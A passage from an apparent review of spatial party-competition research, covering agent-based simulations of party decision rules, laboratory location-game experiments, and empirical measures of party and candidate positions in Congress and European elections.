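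### Parties that want office

Laver's rules leave out parties' desire to join the government, an important motive in countries with coalition governments. Lehrer and Schumacher's *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* adds a stage in which parties form a government after each election. A head of state first proposes the government that parties rank highest, with larger parties' rankings given more weight. It takes office if all its member parties and a parliamentary majority like it at least as much as keeping the old government as a caretaker. Otherwise, the head of state proposes the government ranked next.

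Lehrer and Schumacher also added two rules. A Governator moves towards the position of the outgoing government, and a Satisficing Governator does so only when it is in opposition. Voters are normally distributed in two dimensions, and parties can move at most 0.12 units per election. For each combination of settings, they averaged 500 runs, after letting each continue until its starting point no longer mattered much.

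When all parties use the same rule, adding parties makes vote-seekers (Hunters and Aggregators) move outwards as the centre becomes crowded, but makes office-seekers (both kinds of Governator) move inwards. Predictions about whether more parties cause dispersion therefore depend on the parties' goals.

Even so, Governators can represent voters badly. Once a government is stable, they all converge on its position, which may be off-centre, so no party offers an alternative. On Lehrer and Schumacher's measure, the distance between government policy and voters is about three times as large with eight Governators as with eight Stickers. Aggregators do best on this measure too, except in some extreme cases.

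In another set of simulations, dissatisfied parties switch to a random rule. No rule came to dominate, and the median share of each was close to 20 per cent. However, these simulations don't test the rules against one another very well. Fully office-motivated parties want as many cabinet seats as possible, and their shares add up to 1. Five such parties average 0.2 each, which is less than the lowest payoff that satisfies a party in the simulations, 0.25. Some parties must therefore keep switching whichever rules they use. Parties that care only about policy rarely switch, so they mostly keep the rules they started with.

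### Voters whose views move

Geyer and Mellacher kept Laver's four rules but let voters change their minds. In each period, voters move partway towards the average view of other voters within a certain distance, and partway towards the party they support. If voters ignore each other and move a tenth of the way towards their party each period, a voter at 0.10 who supports a party at 0.40 first moves to 0.13.

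The ranking of the rules changes when voters' views can change. Hunters, which do well when views are fixed, do worse when voters gather in a few clusters, because most small moves then have no effect on the vote. Aggregators do best over a wide range of settings, since they follow their supporters. Predators, which do worst when views are fixed, win most often when parties influence voters strongly and voters influence each other weakly, because a Predator can bring its supporters along as it moves towards a larger party.

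The Predator's success depends on voters moving in a perfectly predictable way. Geyer and Mellacher added a small random shift to each voter's position, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in a space one unit wide. Predators then no longer did best in any of the study's five main scenarios. One reason is that, without these shifts, voters can end up at exactly the same point, where several parties can tie. With the shifts, two Aggregators in the same cluster stand slightly apart, and a Predator that joins one of them helps the other win. As in the static model, a result can depend on exact ties that would be unlikely in a real election.

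### The number of parties and the meaning of equilibrium

In *A computational model of spatial politics*, all parties seek votes by trying small random steps and sometimes accept a step that loses votes. The paper distinguishes Nash equilibrium from two other kinds. In what it calls a static equilibrium, no tiny moves can improve the parties' positions, even if several parties coordinate. In a dynamic equilibrium, parties keep moving but stay within a limited region.

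A dynamic equilibrium can exist where a pure Nash equilibrium does not, as with three parties on a line. The parties' average distance from the centre settles at the same value from different starting points, even though their positions differ between runs. The paper suggests that the Nash equilibrium also disappears with more than three parties, but four vote-maximisers have one, with two at the first quartile and two at the third.

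The table below gives average distances from the centre after 2,000 steps with evenly spread voters (standard errors in brackets). The last column shows the equilibria from earlier sections, rescaled to a line from −1 to 1. For three parties, it shows Shaked's mixed equilibrium.

| Parties | Line, passing allowed | Line, no passing | Plane | Static prediction on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.068 (0.005) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0 |
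| 3 | 0.34 (0.03) | 0.43 (0.03) | 0.35 (0.06) | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.37 (0.01) | 0.37 (0.09) | 0.51 (0.03) | 0.53 |

Two parties stay close to the centre. On the line, their remaining distance from it comes only from the random steps, and most of the increase in distance occurs between two and three parties. Static theory instead predicts a second large jump between three and four. It also places four or five parties further from the centre than the simulation in which parties may pass one another. One likely reason is that an inner party in the four-party equilibrium loses no votes by moving into the gap between the pairs. A party in this model always accepts such a move, so the pairs break up.

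Downs thought that a party would lose credibility if it jumped over a rival. In the simulations without such jumps, three parties end up further from the centre than in those with them, by about twice the standard error of the difference. With four parties the difference is well within the noise, and with five there is none.

Other simulations use an electorate with two peaks in the plane but only one on each issue taken separately. Two parties both go to the centre, as static theory predicts, because every straight line through the centre divides this electorate in half. Four parties divide into two pairs, one at each peak. However, the paper's example of such an electorate is wrong, because it has only one peak in the plane. It combines two normal distributions centred on (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), each with a standard deviation of 1. With these centres, the standard deviation must be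 between 0.3 and about 0.42 to produce two peaks in the plane but one on each issue.

When voters can abstain and extreme voters get extra weight, four parties can end up in the four corners of the square. In *A computational model of spatial politics*, they stay there throughout a run of 5,000 steps. In a longer run with the same settings, they start to switch corners after about 7,000 steps, so the arrangement can look permanent if the simulation is stopped earlier.

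### Too many free choices?

A sceptic could object that such models are too flexible to test. The simulation in Laver and Sergenti's seventh chapter has 111 distinct versions of its five rules. The modeller also chooses the electorate, the survival threshold, the memory setting, the number of moves between elections and the conditions under which new parties appear. Among later versions, Modeling Commons' *Party competition Ch9* gives leaders different levels of appeal unrelated to policy, and *Party competition Ch10* lets them trade off votes against their own policy views. With so many choices, some combination might reproduce almost any party system, so a good fit would be weak evidence of how parties behave.

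Defenders of adaptive models can reply that equilibrium models involve comparable choices. Modellers have to decide what candidates want, who votes, how to break ties, whether new candidates may enter and which equilibrium to use if there are several. These choices can change the forecast completely, as the results for three or more candidates show. They are easier to overlook because modellers usually fix them at the start of a paper and then prove a theorem.

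This reply answers the charge of a double standard, but it doesn't make adaptive models easier to test. An adaptive model also needs a rule for how parties move, which an equilibrium model doesn't need. A simulation covers only the settings that someone has tried, whereas a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. To test an adaptive model properly, researchers would have to choose the rule and settings first and then predict data they had not used. Laver and Sergenti instead used European data to estimate the settings, as Eguíluz notes.

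An advantage of simulations is that other researchers can inspect and change the code, which can reveal choices that a verbal description hides. According to a comment in Fowler's base code, a Hunter keeps its direction if its vote stays the same, but the code makes it turn. As a result, a Hunter with no votes wanders instead of moving in a straight line.

Sensitivity analysis, which reruns a model with many settings, can answer part of the objection by showing which settings matter and whether a result holds only for a few of them. Lehrer and Schumacher drew their settings at random and found that the number of parties had the largest effect on representation. Their regressions explained 99.5 per cent of the variation in how far Aggregators stand from the centre, but only 80.6 per cent for Hunters, whose behaviour is more random. Repeating runs with the same settings also separates real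 differences between rules from chance.

Running more simulations cannot show which rules or settings describe real parties. Even if a rule succeeds in most simulations, it may not be likely to succeed in practice, because the researcher chose the range of settings and how often to try each one. Researchers can also miss the effect of an assumption they never vary. For example, Geyer and Mellacher ran 110.25 million simulations to check how their results changed with the strength of the two influences on voters, but all of these left out the small random shifts that removed the Predator's advantage in a separate check.

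## Laboratory experiments

A laboratory experiment can test whether people follow the decision rules that simulations assume parties follow, because the researcher sets the voters, the payoffs and the number of rounds, and records every choice. Most experiments on spatial competition are about firms choosing locations, and only a few are about candidates. The arithmetic is the same, since a customer who buys from the nearest firm is like a voter who supports the nearest candidate. But experimenters usually pay participants acting as firms by market share, while a candidate may care only about coming first.

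In Shaked's three-player equilibrium, positions 0.25 and 0.5 give the same expected share of the vote. But against two rivals who play the equilibrium strategy, a player at 0.25 comes first in one-sixth of elections, and a player at 0.5 in half. Results from market experiments may therefore apply to parties that want votes or seats, but they don't necessarily apply to candidates who only want to win.

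### Two firms

In 1993, Brown-Kruse, Cronshaw and Schenk asked pairs of subjects to choose locations repeatedly. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, the experimenters drew a ball after each round from an urn in which one ball in eight was red, and a red ball ended the game. A pair could therefore expect to play eight rounds.

In a single round, both firms stand at 0.5 in equilibrium. When the game is repeated, 0.25 and 0.75 also form an equilibrium, because a firm that leaves its quartile can expect its rival to stand at 0.5 from then on. The firms would earn more at the quartiles, but subjects overwhelmingly chose the centre.

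Dix and Auerbach, in *Myopia in dynamic spatial games*, add that the result reversed when subjects could communicate. Those who could communicate chose the quartiles, which maximised their joint profits. In a follow-up by Kruse and Schenk (2000), subjects struggled to find the most profitable pair of locations when customers were unevenly spread, even if the subjects could talk. They did better when the experimenters allowed only two locations, the centre and one edge.

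Duggan and Fey prove that almost any sequence of policies can be an equilibrium if parties and voters are patient. Even so, these experiments suggest that people who can't communicate may settle on the single-round equilibrium. The parallel with elections is loose, however. Firms can raise joint profits by moving apart only if distant customers buy less, which corresponds to voters abstaining when no candidate is close. If everyone votes, two parties have no joint gain to discuss. The experiments also lacked the forward-looking voters on which Duggan and Fey's equilibria depend.

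### Two candidates

Drouvelis and colleagues mention early experiments, which McKelvey and Ordeshook surveyed in 1990, that tested whether candidates who care only about winning office converge to the median voter's favourite position.

Elections without a majority-rule equilibrium are harder to use as a test, because static theory no longer predicts a single platform. Suppose two candidates choose simultaneously from the five platforms in the earlier example with three voters at the corners of a triangle. In equilibrium they choose each of (0.3, 0.3), (0.69, 0.69) and (0.69, −0.68) a third of the time and never choose the other two. If challengers search blindly instead, (0.69, 0.69) wins 40 per cent of elections, and the two platforms that the equilibrium excludes win 9 per cent between them. A few careless choices by subjects could hide the difference on the excluded platforms, so an experiment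 needs many elections. It also needs to record losing platforms as well as winning ones.

Drouvelis and colleagues ran an experiment on elections between two candidates who care about both office and policy. Subjects played sixty elections and sometimes switched between the left-wing and right-wing roles. The treatments varied how uncertain the median voter's position was and the value of office, which could differ between the two candidates.

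In every treatment, the median choice of each side converged to the equilibrium value. Most of the learning took place in the first ten elections, and subjects kept most of it when they switched roles. Changes in the treatments also had the effects that the theory predicts:

- More uncertainty about the median voter pushed the candidates apart.
- Making both candidates care more about office brought them back together.
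- Making only one of them care more about office put both on the same side of the median.
- The distance from the median did not depend on the candidates' own favourite policies.

This is strong support for the static predictions, but in some treatments it is equally strong support for a very simple adaptive rule. Let the median voter be equally likely to be anywhere within h of 0.5, and let office be worth w to the left candidate. As long as the right candidate stands further right and either could win, the payoffs in the model imply that the left candidate does best at

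1/2 − h + w/2.

The rival's position does not appear in this formula. If h is 0.15 and w is 0.36, the left candidate should stand at 0.53 whether the rival is at 0.60 or 0.64. A subject who only looks for the best reply to the rival's last platform will therefore find the equilibrium position in one move, without predicting anything. Convergence in these treatments shows that subjects understood their payoffs, but they could have converged without reasoning their way to an equilibrium.

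The treatment with no pure equilibrium is more informative, because best replies never settle on fixed positions. Subjects' choices were close to the mixed equilibrium in median, range and overall distribution. But each subject entered one position per election, so Drouvelis and colleagues take no view on whether anyone was randomising. Subjects who kept chasing and avoiding each other's positions might have produced a similar spread.

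The fit was worst in the treatment where the two candidates should stand at different definite positions on the same side of the median. Individual choices were still noisy after sixty elections, and the errors leaned towards the centre. In the treatments where both candidates value office equally, the noise shrank over time, although small errors have equally little effect on payoffs in both cases. In the example above, with the rival at 0.64, a left candidate who stands at 0.50 instead of 0.53 loses only 0.0015, when office is worth 0.36. Perhaps the noise persisted because subjects found it odd that a left-wing candidate should stand to the right of the median.

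Experimenters do not control everything that subjects want. Drouvelis and colleagues cite an experiment by Rebecca Morton (1993), designed to test what candidates do if they care only about policy. Her subjects behaved as if they put a weight of about 32 per cent on winning. Subjects who reason perfectly may therefore choose platforms closer to the centre than the theory predicts, because they like to win.

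### Three firms

Collins and Sherstyuk tested Shaked's equilibrium in *Spatial Competition with Three Firms*. They considered three possible reasons why their subjects spread out more than the equilibrium predicts: inexperience, approximate equilibrium behaviour and risk aversion.

The vote-share formula shows how these explanations differ. Against two rivals who follow Shaked's equilibrium, the standard deviation of a player's share is about 6 percentage points if the player locates at 0.25 and 21 points at the centre, 0.5. A cautious player would therefore avoid the centre. According to Dix and Auerbach's summary, subjects avoided both the centre and the edges of the market.

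Caution does not explain choices outside the middle half, at least against these rivals, because a player at 0.2 expects a smaller share than at 0.25, with the same standard deviation. Approximate equilibrium behaviour explains such choices better, because choosing 0.2 instead of 0.25 lowers the expected share by only 2.5 points. Inexperience would also explain them, but then they should become rarer as subjects play more rounds.

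Risk aversion matters here because subjects earn more for a larger share. If the only prize were for coming first, a player would face just two possible payoffs, and risk aversion would give no reason to prefer one position to another with the same chance of winning. An election experiment with a prize only for the winner might therefore produce less dispersion than this one, even with the same subjects.

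### Four firms

Huck, Müller and Vriend (2002), in *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross*, studied how four firms choose locations when customers are evenly spread and always buy. In the static equilibrium, two firms locate at 1/4 and two at 3/4. Subjects' choices formed three clusters, one near each equilibrium location and one at the midpoint, and did not converge to the equilibrium. Over time the midpoint stood out more, while other focal points faded.

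The authors relate this pattern to best-response dynamics, in which each player picks the best position against the others' last choices. The process is easiest to follow on a line with steps of 0.01, starting with all four players at 0.5.

1. Each player sees three rivals at 0.5 and can get 49.5 per cent by standing right beside them, at 0.49 or 0.51.
2. All four move at once. If two go each way, they get 25 per cent each, much less than they expected.
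3. Each player can now expect 48.5 per cent just outside either pair, at 0.48 or 0.52, and only about 1 per cent between the pairs. The players move outwards, and each is indifferent between the two sides.
4. This continues as long as there is more to gain outside. When the pairs are a distance d from the centre, a player expects about 1/2 − d outside them and d between them. The outward movement therefore stops at d = 1/4, which is the equilibrium.
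5. At the equilibrium, a player gets 25 per cent anywhere between the two pairs. Nothing holds the players in place, and some wander into the gap.
6. Often the players don't get that far. Because they are indifferent between the sides, sooner or later all four choose the same one. If they are all at 0.40, each can expect 59.5 per cent at 0.41, so they walk back to the centre together, and the process starts again.

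The centre is thus both the place where the players regroup and a place they can wander to from the equilibrium.

Hanaki and colleagues developed this account into a general model and tested it with theorems and simulations instead of subjects. They put the chance that all k players choose the same side in a given round at (1/2)^(k−1), or one in eight with four players. At that rate, fewer than 4 per cent of the outward movements in the example above would last the 25 rounds needed to reach the quartiles. With eight players, the chance that all choose the same side is one in 128, so larger groups spread further before they return.

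In the simulations, four players were on average within 8 positions of the centre in 90 per cent of periods, and within 15 in 99 per cent. These numbers were the same on lines with 3,001 and 300,001 positions, although the equilibrium is 750 positions from the centre on the first and 75,000 on the second. Players therefore use a smaller share of the line as it becomes finer. Three players provably stay within three positions of the centre in the long run if mistakes are rare enough. A weaker version of this result has been proved for four players, and it requires mistakes to become rarer as the line becomes finer. For more than four players, the evidence comes from the simulations.

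They also prove that no pure equilibrium with four or more players is stochastically stable, which means the players spend almost no time at these equilibria when mistakes are very rare. The proof uses the indifference in step 5. Players who lose nothing by moving can open a large gap, and everyone then jumps into it and lands on the same side of the centre.

Hanaki and colleagues call their result the return of the median voter, and they cite both the three-firm and the four-firm experiments as showing more choices near the centre than equilibrium predicts. That description fits the four-firm experiment but does not fit the three-firm experiment well, because Collins and Sherstyuk reported locations that were significantly more dispersed than in Shaked's equilibrium. Best-response dynamics predict that three players will stand almost exactly at the centre nearly all the time, so they fit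 the three-firm experiment much worse than the static theory they are meant to replace.

Voters are worse off if the players stay at the centre. The average distance from a voter to the nearest candidate is then 1/4 of the line, compared with 1/8 when the four candidates are at the quartiles.

### Moving at any time or all at once

Step 2 depends on the players moving simultaneously. Each correctly calculates that a move from 0.5 to 0.49 will win 49.5 per cent if the others stay put, but the others move too. If three go one way and one goes the other, the three get about 17 per cent each and the fourth gets half. If players could move at any time, the first to leave the centre would get 49.5 per cent, at least until someone responded.

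*Hotelling revisits the lab* (Kephart and Friedman, 2015) compared discrete and continuous time in the four-firm game. In discrete time, where all players moved simultaneously in each period, the results largely matched the earlier one, and subjects failed to converge to the equilibrium. In continuous time, where players could move whenever they liked, subjects clearly converged towards the pairs at the first and third quartiles.

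The equilibrium was the same in both treatments, so the failure in discrete time can't be because people are incapable of reaching it. In some games, however, people move away from the static equilibrium when they can react to one another's current positions, so continuous time doesn't always make static theory more accurate. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), subjects played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Static theory predicts that nobody cooperates. Over 60 seconds of continuous play, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most cases. When the experimenters divided play into eight subperiods, cooperation was less than half as common, and in one-shot games it was close to zero.

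In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain by cooperating, and quick reactions make cooperation safe because a defector enjoys the advantage only for a moment. In the four-firm game, the firms' shares always total 100 per cent, so no agreement can make everyone better off. Quick reactions can still remove the gains from a move that works only until rivals respond. This suggests, though nobody has shown it for elections, that continuous time should favour the static equilibrium when parties compete for a fixed number of votes. If parties could raise total turnout by keeping their positions apart, continuous time might help them collude instead.

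*Continuity, Inertia and Strategic Uncertainty* (2017) tested a simple game in which players choose when to act, and found very different behaviour in discrete and continuous time. Standard theory predicts that any delay in reacting, however short, should make continuous play look like discrete play. In the experiment, behaviour was close to the discrete case when delays were long and approached the perfectly continuous case as delays became shorter.

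Election campaigns probably lie in between. A party can respond to a rival's speech within a day, but a manifesto may stay fixed until the next election. If delays affect location games as they affect this timing game, the static prediction for four parties should be more accurate for positions that are easy to revise.

Taking turns does not fully explain Kephart and Friedman's result either. Hanaki and colleagues ran one version of their simulation in which a single randomly chosen player moved at a time, and another in which players stayed put if their position was already a best reply. In both, the simulated players still spent most of their time near the centre. Human subjects in continuous time must therefore have done something other than make noisy best replies. They may have avoided positions that a rival could quickly squeeze, which would require looking at least one move ahead.

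### What people calculate before they move

Dix and Auerbach recorded what their subjects considered as well as where they ended up, because final positions alone can't show whether people look ahead. They ran 18 sessions with five students each. The students took turns in random order on a 21-by-21 grid, and each could move one square or stay put. Eight computer players stood still along the edge. Each student earned money in proportion to the average number of squares closer to them than to any other player. The average session lasted 68 minutes and about 121 turns, and the average student earned $20. Dix and Auerbach had in mind ride-sharing drivers, who wait for passengers and can see little of their competitors.

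All players could see every position on a shared screen. Each also had a calculator that showed how many squares each player would control for any arrangement of the five. Players could use it to explore their rivals' possible next moves, but few did. They made 24,765 calculations, and in 82 per cent of them they kept all their rivals at their current positions. In 92 per cent, they placed themselves at most one square from their own current position.

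Of the 2,178 moves, 60 per cent were the best available if nobody else moved, compared with roughly 20 per cent if players had picked among five options at random. After the first ten minutes, the figure was 63 per cent. The other 863 moves could reflect mistakes or deeper thinking, and the calculator data help to distinguish the two. In 535 cases, the player had not tested the best immediate move. In 307 cases, or 14 per cent of all moves, the player had tested both the best move and the one they chose, and knowingly gave up some squares. Only these 307 moves suggest that the player was thinking about what rivals would do next. Players gave up an average of 0.82 of a square on them, against 1.74 on the other moves that were not the best. Six of the 90 players made about a quarter of the 307 moves, and 19 players made none.

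Players who looked ahead more often, as measured by these 307 moves, earned no more than others. Players who more often chose the best immediate move earned slightly more. Each additional best move was associated with an estimated gain of about 8 cents, for someone who had around 24 turns in a session. Some of this may reflect that careful people calculate better. Short-sighted play also did well against mostly short-sighted rivals and might do worse against better ones, as the paper acknowledges.

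The design probably encouraged some short-sighted play. Players could get immediate answers about the current arrangement from the calculator, but to look two moves ahead they had to enter many arrangements by hand. A player who reasons many moves ahead may also choose the move that looks best for now, so the 60 per cent does not measure how many players were short-sighted.

Dix and Auerbach argue that their results favour simulations with short-sighted players over static analysis, which often gives several equilibria or none in such games and may be impossible to carry out. They recommend modelling players who usually make the best immediate move and err more often when the options are almost equally good. They say that if such players settle down, they have reached an equilibrium of the static game, though players who move one square at a time may have reached only a local one. In moving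 this way, the subjects were more like parties that follow the gradient than like the players in Hanaki and colleagues' model, who can jump to any point on the line.

### Telling the explanations apart

When subjects fail to reach an equilibrium, the theory may use the wrong equilibrium concept, the subjects may need more time, or they may follow an adjustment rule that does not lead to that equilibrium. The games with three and four firms give the clearest comparison of static theory and best-response dynamics, because the two make different predictions for them.

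| Game | Static equilibrium | Noisy best replies | What subjects did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms | Random positions across the middle half | All almost exactly at the centre | Spread out more than in equilibrium |
| Four firms, moving simultaneously | Pairs at 1/4 and 3/4 | Near the centre, with short outward movements | Formed clusters near 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 |
| Four firms, moving at any time | Pairs at 1/4 and 3/4 | Near the centre | Converged towards 1/4 and 3/4 |

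Static theory fits the results better in the first and third games. In the second, each theory accounts for some of the clusters. An adaptive model that fits all three games would have to allow for cautious players and the timing of moves, and nobody has yet tested such a model on new data.

Lack of time is not a convincing explanation for the four-firm result in discrete time. If subjects had been slowly learning the equilibrium, they should have chosen the midpoint less often over time, but they chose it more often. In Drouvelis and colleagues' experiment, most learning was over after ten of the sixty elections, so the remaining fifty made little difference to the treatment where noise persisted. But in experiments where firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, behaviour that looked settled after 50 periods has changed when play continued for 1,200.

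Differences in practice also complicate the comparison between discrete and continuous play. People who can move whenever they like may make many more moves in a session, and they see the result of each one immediately. They may have reached the quartiles because they had more practice rather than because they moved asynchronously. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same number of moves, with one group moving simultaneously and the other taking turns.

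Experiments cannot easily rule out a wrong equilibrium concept when a game has several equilibria. In the repeated two-firm game, the centre and the quartiles were both equilibria, and which one subjects chose depended on whether they could talk to each other. A theory that allowed both outcomes would have been consistent with either result but would not have predicted which one would occur.

None of these experiments tests whether people copy past winners. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that candidates who do so converge to the centre with four candidates per election but not with five. An experiment could run many four- and five-candidate elections side by side, pay only the winners, and show everyone the winning positions from the previous round. In the four-candidate elections, copying would lead candidates to the centre, whereas static theory with candidates who share votes equally puts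 them at the quartiles. If subjects instead calculated their best reply, as most of Dix and Auerbach's did, they should stay close to the centre in both the four- and five-candidate elections.

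## Evidence from real parties and candidates

Researchers have to estimate where candidates stand in a real election, whereas in an experiment they know the positions exactly. The estimates are good enough to show whether two large parties have converged, but not whether two candidates stand at exactly the same point.

### How researchers measure positions

Researchers mostly measure positions using manifestos, legislators' recorded votes (roll calls), and surveys that ask experts or voters to place parties on a scale. Manifestos contain promises that a party may not keep. Roll calls exist only for candidates who won, and they partly reflect party discipline. Survey respondents use the scale differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 6.

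Hanretty's *Generating party systems* combines several of these sources into one economic left–right scale, on which party positions have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. To place voters on the same scale, it also uses the positions they gave the parties. For example, someone who puts a party scoring −0.2 at 3, a party scoring 0.63 at 6 and themselves at 5 probably stands between those two parties.

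Hanretty's estimates for the British parties after the 2015 election show how precise such measures are. The Conservatives are at 0.99 and Labour at −0.87, a gap more than seven times its standard error, so full convergence between the two main parties is easy to reject. Labour and the Scottish National Party are only 0.02 apart, with a standard error of about 0.27 if the errors are independent, so they could be in the same place or half a unit apart. Data like these therefore cannot show whether parties share a position, which matters a great deal in the static theory of three or more candidates.

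Measurement error also makes parties that agree look different. If two parties share a position and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the estimates will be 0.23 apart on average. A measured gap has to be clearly larger than that to be evidence against convergence.

Measurement error affects tests of dynamic models more, because these models predict changes, and a measured change combines the errors of two estimates. If a party never moves but one year's estimate is too far left, the party will seem to move left and then back to the right. With independent errors, successive measured changes for such a party have a correlation of −0.5, so a Sticker could easily be mistaken for a Hunter that keeps reversing direction. Smoothing the estimates over time reduces this problem but can hide real jumps.

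### Divergence in Congress

Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart found that US House candidates from 1874 to 1996 mostly took their national party's position and adjusted only a little to their district. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* cites similar evidence from Levitt on the Senate, and Bafumi and Herron's finding that members of Congress tended to be more extreme than their constituents.

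These findings rule out full convergence, but competition might still make candidates more moderate than they would like. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler 2004) tested this with very close elections. Which party wins such an election is almost random, and when a Democrat wins, the party has an advantage at the next election because it holds the seat. If candidates moderate only as much as they must, this advantage should shift both parties' candidates to the left, because the Democrat can be more partisan and the Republican has to compromise more.

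Lee and colleagues measured positions with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on about 20 votes per Congress. They used 915 elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 per cent of the two-party vote.

- After the *next* election, the district's representative scored 21.2 points higher if a Democrat had narrowly won the first one.
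- Democrats who had narrowly won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who had.
- A narrow Democratic win made another Democratic win 48 percentage points more likely.

Multiplying the last two figures shows that the change in which party wins should raise the score by about 22.8 points (47.6 × 0.48), enough to account for the whole 21.2-point effect. The remaining −1.6 points are the estimated change in the candidates' own positions, which Lee and colleagues treat as virtually zero. They conclude that voters choose between the candidates' policies but don't change them.

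The result held in every period studied and with other measures of voting, including one based on all roll calls. Districts on either side of the 50 per cent line were also similar in most respects before the election, as they should be if the winner is effectively random. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button 2018) extended the data to 2012, used newer statistical methods, and got the same results. The estimates still do not rule out a modest response. In presidential election years, for example, the estimated change in candidates' positions was −0.1 with a standard error of 2.8, so a shift of about 5 points, roughly a tenth of the gap between the parties, is possible.

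The study also provides evidence against one kind of imitation, though it was not designed to test for it. If every new candidate copied the district's last winner regardless of party, a narrow Democratic win would raise the next representative's score by the full 47.6 points. The actual effect is less than half that, and party turnover explains all of it. Candidates might still copy winners from their own party or from other districts.

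The simplest rule, keeping the same position, fits best. Lee and colleagues note that, in many earlier studies, members of Congress kept the same positions throughout their careers, even after redistricting gave them different voters. But roll calls record what winners do in office, not the campaign offers that spatial models describe. Candidates may promise to be moderate and then break the promise, or voters may not believe them in the first place. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation.

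Candidates who want to follow the polls might also struggle to tell which moves gain votes. Hall and Snyder estimated in 2013 that a Democrat who moves one standard deviation to the right gains only 1.3 to 2 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so one poll could fail to detect the gain from even a large move.

Researchers still disagree about why the parties' candidates differ. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House* uses a survey-based measure of district ideology and finds evidence against theories that attribute the difference to voters' preferences or the positions of primary electorates. It describes its findings as potentially consistent with candidates who care about policy or need resources. The 2024 survey of 27 congressional districts instead attributes part of the divergence to primaries.

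### Equilibria computed from election surveys

Other researchers have tried to explain the divergence with better models of voters. In *A Unified Theory of Party Competition*, Adams, Merrill and Grofman used national election surveys from Britain, France, Norway and the United States to estimate where voters stood and how they chose. They then computed the positions at which no party could gain votes by moving alone, and compared these with the parties' actual positions.

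Their voters differ from Downs's in three ways. Many are loyal to a party for reasons other than policy, they discount parties' claims about how much they will change policy, and they may stay home if no party is attractive enough. Voters loyal to the same party tend to share policy views, which gives each party a reason to appeal to a different part of the electorate.

The share rule from the influencer's game shows how this works. A voter's pull on a party is proportional to G(1 − G), where G is the chance that the voter supports it. Suppose there are four parties, each with a quarter of the voters as its partisans, and that, policy aside, a partisan is three times as likely to vote for their own party as for any one rival. G is then 1/2 for a party's own partisans and 1/6 for everyone else, so each partisan pulls the party 1.8 times as hard as another voter at the same distance. If voters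 care only slightly about policy, every party does best about one-sixth of the way from the average voter's position to that of its own average partisan.

With two parties, the same loyalty gives a G of 3/4 among a party's own partisans and 1/4 among its rival's. G(1 − G) is now equal for the two groups, so loyalty alone does not separate the parties. Abstention can, because a party's own partisans may stay home if it moves too far towards its rival. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* reports that Adams and colleagues studied five US presidential elections between 1980 and 2000 and found that, with abstention included, the main candidates had a reason to diverge in all five. The equilibrium gap was wider when the two parties' partisans were further apart.

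In all four countries, the computed positions correlated well with the actual ones. In Norway and France, they also matched the parties' overall arrangement. In Britain and the United States, the major parties were more extreme than the model predicted. Adams and colleagues explain this by also assuming that politicians care about policy and are unsure who will win.

Most of the improvement over earlier equilibrium models comes from changing the assumptions about voters. With simpler voters, such models usually predict that the parties will meet in the centre, or they have no equilibrium. Adams and colleagues still look for a Nash equilibrium among vote-maximising parties, but they change the assumptions about how people vote, and the parties spread out. For Britain and the United States, they also had to change their assumptions about what the parties want. Grofman had already found that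 relaxing almost any of Downs's assumptions produces some divergence, so a model that predicts only that parties differ achieves little. It is harder to predict the parties' order and how far apart they are.

The equilibrium concept may contribute very little. In the four-party example, a party's best position hardly depends on where its rivals stand, so a party that followed the polls in small steps would end up in the same place as one that calculated its equilibrium position. Aggregator parties, which follow their supporters, would also spread out. To measure what equilibrium adds, researchers would have to keep the same estimated voters and change only the parties' decision rule.

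Schofield and Ozdemir estimated a model of Israel's 1996 election with two policy dimensions, attitudes to the Palestine Liberation Organisation and religion. Voters in the model also take account of each party's valence, or general appeal. The convergence coefficient was too high for all parties to stand at the mean voter position, and they used simulation to find a local equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the two most popular parties, Labor and Likud, were on opposite sides of the centre, and the least popular parties were much further out. Schofield and Ozdemir describe these positions as comparable, though not identical, to the actual ones.

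Comparing predicted and actual party positions is a better test than comparing vote shares. In this kind of model, the valence terms are fitted so that the predicted national shares equal those in the survey, which guarantees a good match. The valences are not fitted to the positions. The remaining differences in Israel and Turkey are then explained by adding activists who give resources to parties in return for policy concessions. This explanation may well be right, but it was added after the errors were known, so it needs to be tested on other elections.

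Vote maximisation also leaves out what happens after an election. In 1992, no majority of the Israeli parliament could agree on a position that all its members preferred to Labor's. The parties on one side of Labor had only 59 of the 120 seats, and Labor was able to run a minority government. A party might therefore give up some votes for a stronger bargaining position. Schofield and Ozdemir argue that less popular parties do not move to the centre, despite the power it can bring, because they would lose too many votes there.

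*Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* cites a study by Dreyer and Bauer of eleven Western European countries from 1977 to 2016, in which parties became more extreme as their electorates polarised, especially where turnout was low. In the costly-voting model, however, the gap between the parties' positions depends on how responsive turnout is, not on its level, and the study did not measure responsiveness.

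### Dynamic models fitted to real competition

Adams's *Party Competition and Responsible Party Government* applies a model with partisan voters to postwar Britain, France and the United States. One chapter covers how parties' policies move in three-party elections that have no long-term equilibrium. A static and a dynamic model can therefore use the same theory of how people vote, which allows a fair comparison. But if partisans keep each party in its own part of the spectrum, both models predict stable, separate parties, and only the details of the parties' movements can distinguish the models.

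In their book, Laver and Sergenti fit a dynamic model to European party systems between 1989 and 2002. They used all the data to find parameter values that could reproduce what happened, rather than setting the values with earlier elections and then predicting the last one, as Eguíluz explains one would expect. These values show how far a party seems to have used a vote-seeking rule, how much its leader's popularity mattered, and where new parties were likely to appear. The estimates are interesting if the model is right, which this exercise does not show.

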